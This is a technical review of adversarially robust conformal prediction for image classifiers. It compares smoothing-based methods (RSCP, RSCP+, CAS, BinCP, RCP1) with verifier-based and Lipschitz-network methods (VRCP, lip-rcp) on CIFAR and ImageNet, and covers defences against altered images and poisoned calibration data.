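In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) calibrated networks on unaltered images with the LAC score and a 90% coverage target, then ran a standard attack on the test images. Coverage dropped to 27.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.2% on CIFAR-100.

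Gendler and colleagues allowed only tiny changes to each image, with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.125. Researchers usually measure changes with this norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR image. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value moves by about 0.002, or roughly half of one brightness level on the usual 256-level scale.

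### Robust coverage

A robust prediction set has to contain the correct label whatever the attacker does within a stated limit. For a clean image X with label Y, the requirement is

P(Y ∈ C(x̃) for every x̃ with ‖x̃ − X‖ ≤ r) ≥ 1 − α.

Here x̃ is an altered version of the image and r is the perturbation radius, the largest change the guarantee covers. With r = 0, the guarantee is ordinary marginal coverage. The user sees only x̃ and doesn't need to know whether anyone has altered it.

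The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, and the radii in this literature are small. Most of the CIFAR-10 results below concern radii of 0.5 or less, while random noise that moves every colour value by five brightness levels has a norm of about 1.1. Robust guarantees at these radii therefore don't cover even mild sensor noise.

Robust coverage is still an average over images, and it requires the clean images to be exchangeable with the calibration images. An attacker who chooses which images to submit can push coverage below the guaranteed level without altering them, by sending only images from a poorly covered class.

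### Why averaging over noisy copies helps

A tiny change to an image can move a network's score a long way. Randomized smoothing replaces the score with an average that can't move as fast. The user adds random Gaussian noise to every colour value, computes the score of the noisy copy, and repeats this many times:

s̄(x, y) = average of s(x + v, y) over random noise v with standard deviation σ.

With σ = 0.25, the noise has a norm of about 14, more than 100 times the norm of the attacker's change (0.125). The distributions of noisy copies of the original and altered images therefore overlap by about 80%, so the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.2, however erratic the network is.

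A more precise bound depends on the starting value:

s̄(x̃, y) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(s̄(x, y)) + r/σ).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With r = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, r/σ is 0.5, so an attacker can raise an average score of 0.50 to at most 0.69, and one of 0.90 to at most 0.96.

Increasing the noise level σ makes r/σ smaller but also hides the object in the picture. Gendler and colleagues found that networks trained only on clean images often gave large, uninformative sets, so they trained on noisy images too. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, the sets were smallest when σ was about twice the radius r.

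### RSCP raises the threshold

Gendler and colleagues turned this bound into a method called randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP):

1. For each calibration image, compute the average score of the recorded label over noisy copies and apply Φ⁻¹ to it.
2. Compute the threshold q from these values in the usual way.
3. For a new image x̃, include every label y for which Φ⁻¹(s̄(x̃, y)) ≤ q + r/σ.

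The clean image is exchangeable with the calibration images, so its recorded label has a transformed score of at most q with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, an attacker can raise the score to at most q + r/σ, so the label stays in the set.

Suppose the threshold corresponds to an average LAC score of 0.78, so that a label needs an average probability of at least 22% to be included. With r/σ = 0.5, the raised threshold corresponds to a score of 0.90, and a probability of about 10% is enough. Robustness therefore adds labels to the prediction sets, even for unaltered images.

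Averaging the scores helps even without adjusting the threshold. With averaged LAC scores, coverage was 86.8% on CIFAR-10 and 87.1% on CIFAR-100 under an attack designed for averaged scores, though a stronger attack might lower coverage further. The same bound gives a limit for all attacks within the radius. If about 80% of the calibration scores are at least r/σ below the threshold, coverage can't fall below about 80%.

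### The sampling error that RSCP left out

The RSCP proof uses the exact average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute for a neural network. Gendler and colleagues estimated it from 256 noisy copies per CIFAR image and left a bound on the estimation error to future work. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) points out that without such a bound, the guarantee doesn't hold for the estimated version, which is the one people run.

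Bounding the error separately for each calibration image works badly, because the threshold depends on all of them. With 10,000 calibration images and 99.9% confidence in each bound, the chance that every bound holds is 0.999^10,000, or less than 1 in 20,000.

Yan and colleagues avoid this in a corrected version called RSCP+ by treating the estimate itself as the score. Every image gets its own independent noise, so the estimated scores of the calibration images and of the clean new image are exchangeable. The estimation error then matters only for the new image, once for its clean version and once for its altered version. Hoeffding's inequality limits each error to

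b = √(ln(1/β) / (2N)),

where N is the number of noisy copies and β is the probability that the limit fails. To make up for two possible failures, the user calibrates at 1 − α + 2β. Writing ŝ for the estimated average and q for its threshold, RSCP+ includes a label if

ŝ(x̃, y) − b ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q + b) + r/σ).

With β = 0.001, b is 0.116 for 256 copies and 0.058 for 1,024 copies. Both values are large for a score between 0 and 1. For the earlier threshold of 0.78 and r/σ = 0.5, a label enters the set with 1,024 copies if its estimated score is at most 0.99, so an average probability of about 1% is enough. With 256 copies the limit is 1.08, and since no score exceeds 1, every label enters.

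In the experiments, too, RSCP+ with the ordinary LAC or APS score returned all ten labels on CIFAR-10 and all 100 on CIFAR-100. These tests used radius 0.125, σ = 0.25, 256 copies and a 90% target.

Yan and colleagues made the sets useful again by changing the score before averaging. They rank each score against those of 500 separate labelled images, then apply a steep curve that moves ranks below the 90% point close to 0 and ranks above it close to 1. Few averaged scores then lie just above the threshold, so raising the threshold adds fewer labels. With LAC as the starting score, the average set shrank to 2.29 labels on CIFAR-10 and 26.1 on CIFAR-100. Training the network to produce small robust sets reduced the CIFAR-100 average further to 18.3 but made no difference on CIFAR-10.

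Increasing the number of noisy copies also makes the prediction sets smaller. On CIFAR-10, the average size fell from 2.29 labels with 256 copies to 1.95 with 1,024 and 1.82 with 4,096. Each copy requires a separate run of the network, so using 4,096 copies takes 16 times as much computation as using 256.

### CAS uses the whole distribution of scores

RSCP uses only a label's average score over the noisy copies, which discards information about how the scores are spread. An average of 0.5 could mean that every copy scores exactly 0.5, or that half score 0 and half score 1. RSCP has to allow for an attack that raises the average to 0.69 in both cases, although in the first there are no high-scoring copies for the attacker to make more common.

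*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) uses this difference in a method called CAS. CAS records what share of the noisy copies score below each of several values and computes how far the average could rise given those shares. If all copies score close to 0.5, the limit stays close to 0.5. The tighter limits make the prediction sets smaller than RSCP's, with the same guarantee.

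CAS can also compute worst-case scores for the calibration images instead of for new images. For each calibration image, it finds the highest average score an attacker could give the recorded label, and it sets the threshold from these scores. The new image's worst-case score is exchangeable with them, and the score the user sees can't exceed it. This method requires one worst-case score per calibration image instead of one for every label of every new image.

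The drawback is that CAS needs many noisy copies of each image, and its experiments used 10,000. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) report in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* that the correction for sampling error makes CAS sets much larger with fewer than 2,000 copies. On ImageNet, CAS returned every label at a 90% coverage target even with 2,000 copies. They suspect the large number of classes is the cause, since the correction has to hold for all of them at once. The same problem could affect CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, though less severely.

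### BinCP counts votes

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's own method, BinCP, turns each noisy copy into a yes-or-no vote on each label:

1. A copy votes for a label if the label's score is at most a cut-off τ.
2. A label enters the set if at least 60% of the copies vote for it.
3. The calibration images determine τ, so that the recorded label passes this test for 90% of images.
4. For robustness, τ stays the same and the required share of votes falls from 0.6 to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − r/σ).

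With r/σ = 0.5, the share of votes a label needs to enter the prediction set drops from 60% to 40%. An attacker can't push a label from 60% of the votes to below 40%, so any label that would have entered the clean image's set also enters the altered image's set. The calculation is the same for every image and label, so the user does it only once.

Using votes also takes fewer copies, because error limits are tighter for shares than for averages of arbitrary numbers. If all 150 copies vote for a label, the exact limit for shares puts the true share at 95.5% or more, with a 0.1% chance of error. Hoeffding's inequality gives only 84.8%. The advantage is smaller when the votes are evenly split. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that about 150 copies are enough for small robust sets on CIFAR-10.

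BinCP can avoid sampling error altogether if changes to the image are instead measured by the sum of the absolute changes to all colour values. It then uses specially structured noise for which the shares can be computed exactly.

### RCP1 uses a single noisy copy

Running a large network even 150 times per image can be too slow. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) introduces RCP1, which needs only one run per image. RCP1 adds noise once to each calibration image and each new image, then runs standard conformal prediction with a stricter target.

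It works because the coverage probability itself is an average over noise. Suppose that, with the threshold fixed, the set for a clean image contains the correct label for a share p of all possible noise draws. An attacker can reduce this share to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). The share p differs between images, but this function curves upwards, so the average of its values is at least its value at the average p. If coverage on clean images is at least 1 − α′, coverage on altered images is therefore at least

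Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α′) − r/σ).

To get 90% robust coverage at radius 0.125 with σ = 0.5, the user reverses the formula and calibrates at

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + 0.125/0.5) = Φ(1.28 + 0.25) ≈ 93.7%.

With 1,000 calibration images, the threshold is then the 939th smallest score instead of the 901st. RCP1 requires no correction for sampling error because it never estimates an average.

RCP1's guarantee differs slightly from that of the other methods. It only ensures that the sets for altered images contain the correct label often enough on average over the noise. RSCP+, CAS and BinCP ensure that if the clean image's set contains the correct label, the altered image's set does too, apart from a small allowance for sampling error. RCP1's sets for the same image can also vary noticeably between runs, more than BinCP's.

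The noise must therefore be unknown to the attacker. An attacker who knows the exact noise the system will add can treat the system as an ordinary classifier with a fixed shift in its input, and tailor the change to it. Zargarbashi and colleagues confirm that an attacker can break RCP1's coverage if the noise is fixed. A deployed system should draw fresh, unpredictable noise after each image arrives. The sampling corrections in the other methods also need this, since they assume the noise is independent of the attacker's change.

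### Set sizes on CIFAR-10

The table gives average set sizes for a 90% target and the LAC score. The classifiers are ResNets trained with the same amount of noise as the method adds. CAS and BinCP used 2,000 noisy copies per image and RCP1 used one. The RCP1 results come from a separate paper, so small differences may reflect the choice of images.

| Noise σ | Radius r | CAS | BinCP | RCP1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
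| 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.18 | 1.95 | 2.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 4.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.82 | 3.48 | 10.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 2.95 | 2.56 | 2.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.27 | 2.84 | 3.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.22 | 3.52 | 5.30 |

BinCP produces the smallest sets throughout, and its advantage over CAS grows with stricter coverage targets. At 95% coverage, with the noise level σ and the radius r both at 0.25, CAS averaged 6.75 labels and BinCP 3.30. The best amount of noise depends on the radius. For CAS, σ = 0.25 gives smaller sets at the two smaller radii, but σ = 0.50 gives much smaller sets at a radius of 0.50.

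RCP1 returns ten labels at a radius of 0.50 because the calibration set is small. With σ = 0.25, the method has to calibrate at 99.95%, which requires more than 1,900 images for a finite threshold, but the experiment had only about 200. A larger calibration set would allow smaller prediction sets, although such a strict target would still admit many labels.

All these sets cover more unaltered images than the target requires. With σ and r both 0.25, coverage on unaltered images was 97.9% for CAS, 96.9% for BinCP and 99.0% for RCP1. Users who face no attack therefore get larger sets than they need to reach the target coverage.

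RCP1's advantage is speed. Zargarbashi and colleagues timed a system that removes the noise with a generative network, then classifies the image with a vision transformer. On an NVIDIA H100 processor, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took about one second with one copy each and 2 minutes 19 seconds with 128 copies each. They found RCP1's sets were about as small as those BinCP produces with roughly 70 to 110 copies, so BinCP is the better choice when the user has time to process several hundred copies.

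RSCP+ is missing from the table because its published results use a different setup. Yan and colleagues used 5,250 of the 10,000 test images to calibrate and to adjust the score. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski repeated the method with about 380 images and got larger sets than with BinCP. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) instead computes bounds on the network's outputs. Researchers disagree about which approach gives smaller sets, as the next section discusses.

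### Attacks that enlarge the sets

Robust coverage doesn't limit set size, so an attacker can leave the correct label in the set and try to add wrong ones. If a system sends every image with a large set to human reviewers, such an attack could overwhelm them with easy images.

Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, developed an attack that aims to enlarge prediction sets. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's error rate or threshold, so keeping them secret does not protect against it. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, the attack produced larger sets than the existing attacks they compared it with.

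Bao and colleagues defend against the new attack with a form of conformal training that uses images altered by it. They report that the resulting network was more robust to this attack and to others. Unlike the smoothing methods, this training gives no guarantee against untried attacks.

Smoothing limits how much an attacker can enlarge a set, because the bound on changes in average scores covers decreases as well as increases. In RSCP with exact averages, an attacker can lower a label's transformed score by at most r/σ, so a label can enter the altered image's set only if its clean score is at most q + 2r/σ. In the earlier example, the set for the unaltered image contains labels with an average probability of at least 10%. The attacker can add only labels with an average probability between about 4% and 10%, and a clear photograph of a ship may have none.

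### Calibrating on altered images

A simpler defence is to attack the calibration images before computing the threshold. If the attacker later uses the same attack with the same strength, the altered calibration images and the altered new images are exchangeable, so the ordinary guarantee holds for the new images. The sets can be smaller than those of the smoothing methods because the threshold only has to allow for the damage this attack does.

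The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker uses a different method. An attack finds a harmful change that may not be the worst one within the radius, so a stronger attack can push scores above the threshold. Bao and colleagues criticise many earlier defences for targeting particular attacks.

In 2023, Subhankar Ghosh and colleagues proposed a weaker guarantee that lies between these approaches. Their method uses many altered versions of each calibration image and sets a threshold that covers a chosen share of them. The resulting prediction sets are smaller than those that protect against the worst case. The guarantee suits random disturbances better than deliberate attacks, because an attacker will look for the versions that the threshold leaves out.

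### Poisoned calibration and training data

All these methods assume that the calibration data are clean. In data poisoning, an attacker alters these data and can lower the threshold, so the sets for all future images are more likely to miss the correct label. Einbinder and colleagues found that random labelling mistakes usually raise the threshold, but an attacker can choose mistakes that lower it.

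If someone alters at most m calibration examples, the k-th smallest score in the clean data can't be higher than the (k + m)-th smallest score in the altered data. With 1,000 calibration images, a 90% target and up to ten altered examples, the user can therefore keep the guarantee by taking the 911th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 901st. The drawback is that if nobody has altered anything, average coverage is about 91% rather than the 90% target.

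The paper that introduced CAS finds tighter limits by searching for the worst case among the changes an attacker could have made. In its CIFAR-10 test, changing one calibration label reduced the coverage of standard sets from 89.7% to 87.2%, and changing two reduced it to 85.9%. Coverage of the protected sets stayed at about 90% in both cases. On clean data, sets averaged 1.41 labels without protection, 1.58 with protection against one changed label, and 1.62 with protection against two.

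An attacker can also alter the calibration images without changing their labels. At radius 0.12, prediction sets averaged 1.84 labels with protection against three altered calibration images and 3.17 with protection against changes to all of them. At radius 0.25, protection against changes to all of them raised the average to 7.32. A user can combine these thresholds with CAS's protection for new images, so that the guarantee holds even if an attacker alters both the calibration images and the new ones.

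Poisoning only the training data doesn't break the standard guarantee, which holds for any classifier, but it can make the prediction sets larger. It can also make the network misclassify images with a particular mark, and coverage of such images can fall sharply if the calibration set contains none of them.

Most earlier work certifies coverage only when the attacker alters the calibration data, according to *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024). That paper develops prediction sets intended to stay reliable under worst-case changes to both the training and calibration data. Existing protections for ordinary classifiers don't transfer directly because they certify a single predicted label, while a prediction set has several labels and also depends on the calibration data.

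## Guarantees for maliciously altered images through bounds on the network

Smoothing treats the network as a black box and adds noise to limit how fast its average scores can change. The alternative is to use the network's weights to calculate how far its outputs could move under any change within the perturbation radius. This calculation involves no randomness, so it has no sampling error, and the same image always gets the same prediction set. However, it requires access to the weights and becomes harder as the network grows.

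### How a verifier bounds a network's outputs

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, an image and a radius, and returns a lower and an upper limit for each output. The limits hold for every image within the radius, even though there are too many to test one by one.

The simplest verifiers pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a colour value is 0.5 and an attacker can move it by 0.1, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron doubles the value and another copies it, which gives ranges of 0.8 to 1.2 and 0.4 to 0.6. A third neuron subtracts the copy from the double, so its result always equals the original value and stays between 0.4 and 0.6. The verifier, however, calculates a minimum of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and a maximum of 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. This range is valid but three times as wide as the true one, because the calculation does not account for both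 neurons depending on the same input. Such errors build up over many layers.

A verifier called CROWN reduces this problem by writing each neuron's limits as a linear function of the pixel values. In the example, it would find the exact range. But most networks also use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. If a neuron's input could be either positive or negative, CROWN encloses the ReLU curve between two straight lines, which widens the limits again. A slower version, α-CROWN, adjusts the lines to get tighter limits.

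Complete verifiers compute the exact limits, but only for small networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that computing them is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Conformal prediction can use approximate limits. Limits that are too wide make the prediction sets larger, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

### Bounding at test time or at calibration time

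Linus Jeary and colleagues combined verifiers with conformal prediction in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*. Their method, VRCP, uses the LAC score, so an upper limit on a label's probability gives a lower limit on its score, and the reverse. It comes in two versions. VRCP-I runs the verifier at test time:

1. Compute the threshold q from unaltered calibration images in the usual way.
2. For a new image, compute the highest probability each label could have on any image within the radius.
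3. Include a label if one minus this highest probability is at most q.

If the threshold is 0.78, a label normally needs a probability of at least 22% to be included in the prediction set. Suppose the network gives "dog" 15%, but the verifier finds that it could give "dog" up to 25% on a nearby image. VRCP-I then includes "dog" in the set.

The clean image lies within the radius of the image the user received, so the lowest possible score of the recorded label is no higher than its score on the clean image. By the ordinary guarantee, the clean score is at most q with probability at least 1 − α. The set therefore includes the recorded label with at least that probability.

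VRCP-C runs the verifier at calibration time instead:

1. For each calibration image, compute the lowest probability its recorded label could have on any image within the radius. One minus this probability is the worst-case score.
2. Compute the threshold from the worst-case scores.
3. For a new image, use the ordinary scores.

The proof is the same as for CAS with worst-case calibration scores. The worst-case score of the clean new image is exchangeable with those of the calibration images, and an attacker can't raise the label's actual score above that worst-case score.

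Both versions can only add labels to the standard set for the same image, and they differ mainly in when the computation happens. On an NVIDIA A40 processor, α-CROWN took about 0.5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 7.2 seconds per CIFAR-100 image, where the network was larger. At that speed, VRCP-C takes about nine hours to process 4,500 CIFAR-100 calibration images but then handles new images as fast as the standard method, while VRCP-I takes 7.2 seconds for every new image. On TinyImageNet, Jeary and colleagues used the faster CROWN, which took about 0.2 seconds per image. Computing smoothed scores took 0.09 seconds per image on the CIFAR datasets and 0.24 seconds on TinyImageNet.

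VRCP-I has the advantage that the user can choose a different radius for each image. With VRCP-C, a new radius requires a new calibration.

### VRCP on the three datasets

Jeary and colleagues tested VRCP on small convolutional networks with four to six layers. These networks classified 76.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, 55.7% of CIFAR-100 images and 29.7% of TinyImageNet images. None of them were trained on noisy or attacked images, because the researchers assumed that the attacker's strength is unknown in advance.

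The coverage target was 90%. Each of 50 random splits used 4,500 images for calibration and 5,000 for testing. The attack, projected gradient descent, changed each image in 100 small steps, each in a direction that made the network's answer worse, while keeping the total change within the radius. The radius was 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the other two datasets.

For comparison, Jeary and colleagues ran RSCP+, the corrected smoothing method, with 1,024 noisy copies per image. They also ran the version that transforms the score before averaging, which used another 500 labelled images. The table gives coverage under attack and average set size.

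| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.8% / 1.72 | 89.0% / 6.70 | 88.6% / 38.20 |
| RSCP+ | 100% / 10.00 | 100% / 100.00 | 100% / 200.00 |
| RSCP+, transformed score | 98.3% / 8.36 | 92.5% / 26.38 | 93.1% / 90.64 |
| VRCP-I | 98.6% / 4.45 | 97.1% / 22.53 | 95.8% / 72.49 |
| VRCP-C | 99.5% / 5.02 | 98.3% / 23.68 | 96.5% / 77.76 |

The attack reduced the coverage of standard sets by only one to two points. VRCP-I protects against every possible attack within the radius, but its sets are 1.9 to 3.4 times as large as the standard ones. On TinyImageNet they contain more than a third of all labels.

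VRCP's coverage is also well above the 90% it guarantees. VRCP-C covered 96.5% to 99.5% of the attacked images. It would have covered about 90% if the verifier's limits were exact and the attack always found the worst change, so the limits must be loose, or the attack must be far from the worst case, or both. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so the true worst-case coverage of the standard sets could be well below the 88% or 89% in the table.

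RSCP+ without the transformation returned every label on all three datasets. With it, the results depended heavily on which 500 images the method used for the transformation. Some splits gave reasonably small sets, and others gave sets with every label. The 95% confidence interval for the average size is ±9.7 labels on CIFAR-100 and ±20.1 on TinyImageNet, so VRCP-I's smaller averages there could be due to chance, but the difference on CIFAR-10 is clear.

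VRCP-I's sets were 5% to 11% smaller than VRCP-C's. Both versions also work with other measures of how much an image has changed. In one CIFAR-10 test, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.001. Standard sets covered 87.2% of images with 1.74 labels on average, VRCP-I covered 94.7% with 2.26, and VRCP-C covered 93.1% with 2.34.

### How small a radius of 0.03 is

What a radius means in terms of visible change depends on how the images are scaled. Jeary and colleagues don't state the scale of the CIFAR images, but their attack moved in steps of 1/255, which is exactly one brightness level if colour values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a change with a norm of 0.03, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, moves each value by

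0.03 / √3,072 = 0.00054,

or about a seventh of a brightness level. A radius of 0.02 allows about a tenth of a level.

Ordinary image files store only whole brightness levels. An attacker who must submit such a file can change at most 58 of the 3,072 values by one level each and stay within a radius of 0.03. Rounding a resized photograph to whole levels typically causes a change with a norm of about 0.06, twice the radius.

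TinyImageNet pictures have 12,288 colour values, so a radius of 0.02 allows even less change per value, about a twentieth of a level. Jeary and colleagues rescaled these values to between −1 and 1. If the radius applies after this step, the permitted change is half as large.

These radii are also much smaller than 0.125, the radius at which Gendler and colleagues' attack reduced coverage on CIFAR-10 to 27.3%. The small losses in the VRCP table therefore don't mean that standard sets are safe against attacks too small for people to see.

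### Networks that cannot change quickly

Verification is difficult because ordinary networks can react to small changes in complicated ways. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, avoid the difficulty by building networks whose outputs can only change slowly. A network f has a Lipschitz constant of L if, for any two images x and x′,

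‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

With L = 1, changing an image by a norm of 0.03 can't move any logit by more than 0.03.

For an ordinary network, finding the smallest valid L is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid value, but it is usually much too large. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, the product is 1,024, even if no change to an image is doubled by all ten layers. Massena and colleagues instead constrain every layer during training so that it never enlarges a change. They also favour layers that preserve the size of most changes, which keeps the limit close to the network's actual behaviour.

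Their method, lip-rcp, uses a score based on the sigmoid curve:

s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((z_y − b) / T),

where z_y is the label's logit, and b and T are settings the user chooses. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so within a radius r the score of a label can change by at most r/(4T) if L is 1. The lowest possible score is therefore

s(x, y) − r/(4T).

This single subtraction replaces the verifier. Because the amount is the same for every image and label, subtracting it at test time gives the same sets as adding it to the calibration scores. With r = 0.03, T = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.78, the method admits labels with scores up to 0.855. A tighter version adds r to the logit before applying the sigmoid, which lowers the limit to about 0.83 without extra computation.

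The softmax probability works less well here than the sigmoid score. To find its highest possible value, the user has to assume that the label's own logit rises by r and all the others fall by r, although there may be no single change to the image that does all of this. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes the same weakness in Lipschitz bounds generally, since they allow for output changes that no permitted input change can produce. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.03 and a 90% target, a network with 25 million parameters gave sets averaging 1.72 labels with the sigmoid score and 2.38 with softmax.

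Massena and colleagues repeated the VRCP experiment with the same numbers of calibration and test images, over 25 random splits. They report that lip-rcp gave smaller sets than VRCP and the smoothing methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with coverage closer to the 90% target. In this comparison, VRCP used its own small networks, while lip-rcp could use much larger ones because it needs little computation.

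On ImageNet, where VRCP was too slow to run, lip-rcp's sets averaged 111 of the 1,000 labels at a radius of 0.02, with 97.4% coverage and a running time of 0.012 seconds per image. The smoothing method CAS, using 1,024 noisy copies of each image, took 7.9 seconds per image and returned all 1,000 labels. Massena and colleagues ran CAS on only 500 images because it needs so much computation, but lip-rcp's sets averaged 118.5 labels on a sample of the same size, so the small sample doesn't explain the difference.

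The known rate of change also helps against poisoned calibration images. In a CIFAR-10 test with 4,750 calibration images and a radius of 0.25, protecting against 50 altered images raised the average set size only from 2.07 to 2.19 labels.

The main drawback is that the user has to train a special network. On TinyImageNet, this took about 10% longer than training an otherwise identical network without the constraints. The constraints can also reduce accuracy. In the poisoning test, the constrained network classified 72.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94% for the ordinary ResNet in Chau and colleagues' experiments. Standard attention layers, the core of vision transformers, have no Lipschitz constant, so lip-rcp can't use a pre-trained transformer. Lip-rcp also covers only changes measured by the Euclidean norm.

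### Auditing standard sets under attack

A user who prefers the smaller standard sets can keep the standard threshold and calculate how far an attack could reduce coverage. Massena and colleagues do this with a second batch of labelled images, separate from the calibration set:

1. Compute the threshold q from the calibration images as usual.
2. For each image in the second batch, compute the highest score its recorded label could have within the radius. With lip-rcp, this is the ordinary score plus r/(4T).
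3. Count the share of images for which this score is at most q.

Attacks within the radius can't remove the recorded label from the sets of these images, so the share estimates a minimum for coverage under attack. Using the lowest possible scores in step 2 likewise estimates a maximum.

Because the second batch is finite, the estimate needs a margin. Massena and colleagues take it from the binomial distribution and make it wide enough to hold for all radii at once, so the user doesn't have to guess the attacker's strength beforehand. Suppose 4,400 of 5,000 images pass the test in step 3 at a radius of 0.03. The raw estimate is 88%, and at a confidence level of 99.99% the guaranteed minimum is about 85%. (The proof subtracts a further 1/m, where m is the number of images in the second batch. The main theorem omits this term, but it is only 0.02 points here.)

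The audit applies to the specific threshold the user has, not to an average over calibration sets. It requires images drawn independently from one source, so an audit on clean, well-lit photographs doesn't cover attacks on dark ones.

In CIFAR-10 audits with 3,000 calibration images and 5,000 other images, the guaranteed minimums were higher for Lipschitz networks than for the small VRCP network, which was bounded with CROWN. The two kinds of network differ both in robustness and in how tightly they can be bounded, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributes to the gap. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, Massena and colleagues could compute the minimums only for the Lipschitz networks.

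They use a separate batch because they found a mistake in earlier audits. Gendler and colleagues, and later the paper that introduced CAS, computed the minimum from the same calibration images that set the threshold. The coverage probability in their theorem is a fixed number, but a minimum computed from calibration images varies with the sample and can be too high by chance. Gendler and colleagues' proof relies on a result that holds only for a level fixed in advance.

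If 80% of the calibration scores are far enough below the threshold to stay below it under attack, 80% is therefore an estimate of coverage under attack, not a guaranteed minimum. With 1,000 calibration images, the sampling error of this share is about 1.3 percentage points, so the estimate is probably close. The mistake doesn't affect the guarantees for robust prediction sets, which rest on a different theorem.

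### Which approach gives smaller sets

Both groups who bound the network directly report smaller sets than smoothing gives. Zargarbashi and colleagues, who developed the single-copy smoothing method RCP1, report the opposite for CIFAR-10 at similarly small radii. The published CIFAR-10 results come from very different experiments, all with a 90% target:

| Method | Network | Radius | Noise σ | Noisy copies | Set size |
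|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRCP-I | Small, 76.5% accuracy | 0.03 | none | none | 4.45 |
| RSCP+, transformed score | Small, 76.5% accuracy | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1,024 | 8.36 |
| lip-rcp | Lipschitz, 25 million parameters | 0.03 | none | none | 1.72 |
| lip-rcp | Lipschitz, 10.7 million parameters | 0.03 | none | none | 1.89 |
| CAS | Lipschitz, 10.7 million parameters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1,024 | 2.30 |
| RCP1 | ResNet trained with noise | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.16 |
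| BinCP | ResNet trained with noise | 0.06 | 0.25 | 200 | 2.14 |

RCP1 and BinCP protect against changes twice as large as the other methods do, yet their sets are less than half the size of VRCP-I's. VRCP's advantage over RSCP+ is therefore weak evidence about smoothing in general. The comparison with lip-rcp is closer. At a radius of 0.03, RCP1 would have to calibrate at 91.9% instead of 93.6%, so its sets would be somewhat smaller than 2.16 labels, perhaps near the size of lip-rcp's.

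The amount of noise explains part of the disagreement. Both groups that favour bounds set σ to twice the radius, following Gendler and colleagues. That rule came from an experiment with a radius of 0.125 and a σ of 0.25. At a radius of 0.03 it gives a σ of only 0.06, so smoothing has to allow for the same ratio of radius to noise even though the attacker is much weaker. In the earlier RSCP+ example with 1,024 copies, labels with an average probability of about 1% entered the prediction set at this ratio. With σ = 0.25 at a radius of 0.03, a label would need about 8%, which excludes many more labels. However, the VRCP networks might have classified such noisy images poorly, because they hadn't been trained on noisy images.

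The choice and number of noisy copies also matter. CAS's sets grow quickly below 2,000 copies, and Massena and colleagues used only 1,024 when they compared it with lip-rcp. BinCP needs far fewer copies, but it also fails with too few. At a radius of 0.06 with σ = 0.25, its sets contained all ten labels with 30 copies, about 3.5 with 40 and 2.1 with 200.

Zargarbashi and colleagues' own comparison favours smoothing in a different way. They combined a network that removes noise with a vision transformer that had 97.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, then compared RCP1's set sizes with the published figures for VRCP and lip-rcp. Much of the difference in set size may come from the classifier. If the transformer still classifies more than 92% of the noisy images correctly, RCP1 can meet its target at a radius of 0.03 with about one label per image. VRCP's network has 76.5% accuracy, so it needs more labels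 than that to meet the target even without an attack.

A user who can choose any network may still regard this as a fair test, since neither VRCP nor lip-rcp could have used the transformer, but someone who has to keep a particular network needs a comparison on that network. Jeary and colleagues made such comparisons, but only with RSCP+ and with networks that had never trained on noisy images. Massena and colleagues compared lip-rcp with CAS on a single network with 10.7 million parameters. Lip-rcp's sets were 18% smaller, and a full run took 10 seconds, compared with 2,615 for CAS. CROWN ran out of memory. But the network was built for lip-rcp, and Massena and colleagues acknowledge not tuning the noise for CAS. Lip-rcp also had lower coverage (92.8% against 94.6%), which accounts for some of the difference in size.

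Results on ImageNet favour smoothing more clearly, since RCP1 protects against larger changes with far fewer labels. With a ResNet and σ = 0.5, RCP1's sets averaged 14 labels at a radius of 0.06 and 34 at 0.25, while lip-rcp's averaged 111 at a radius of 0.02. The two methods again used different networks, and RCP1's guarantee holds only on average over the noise.

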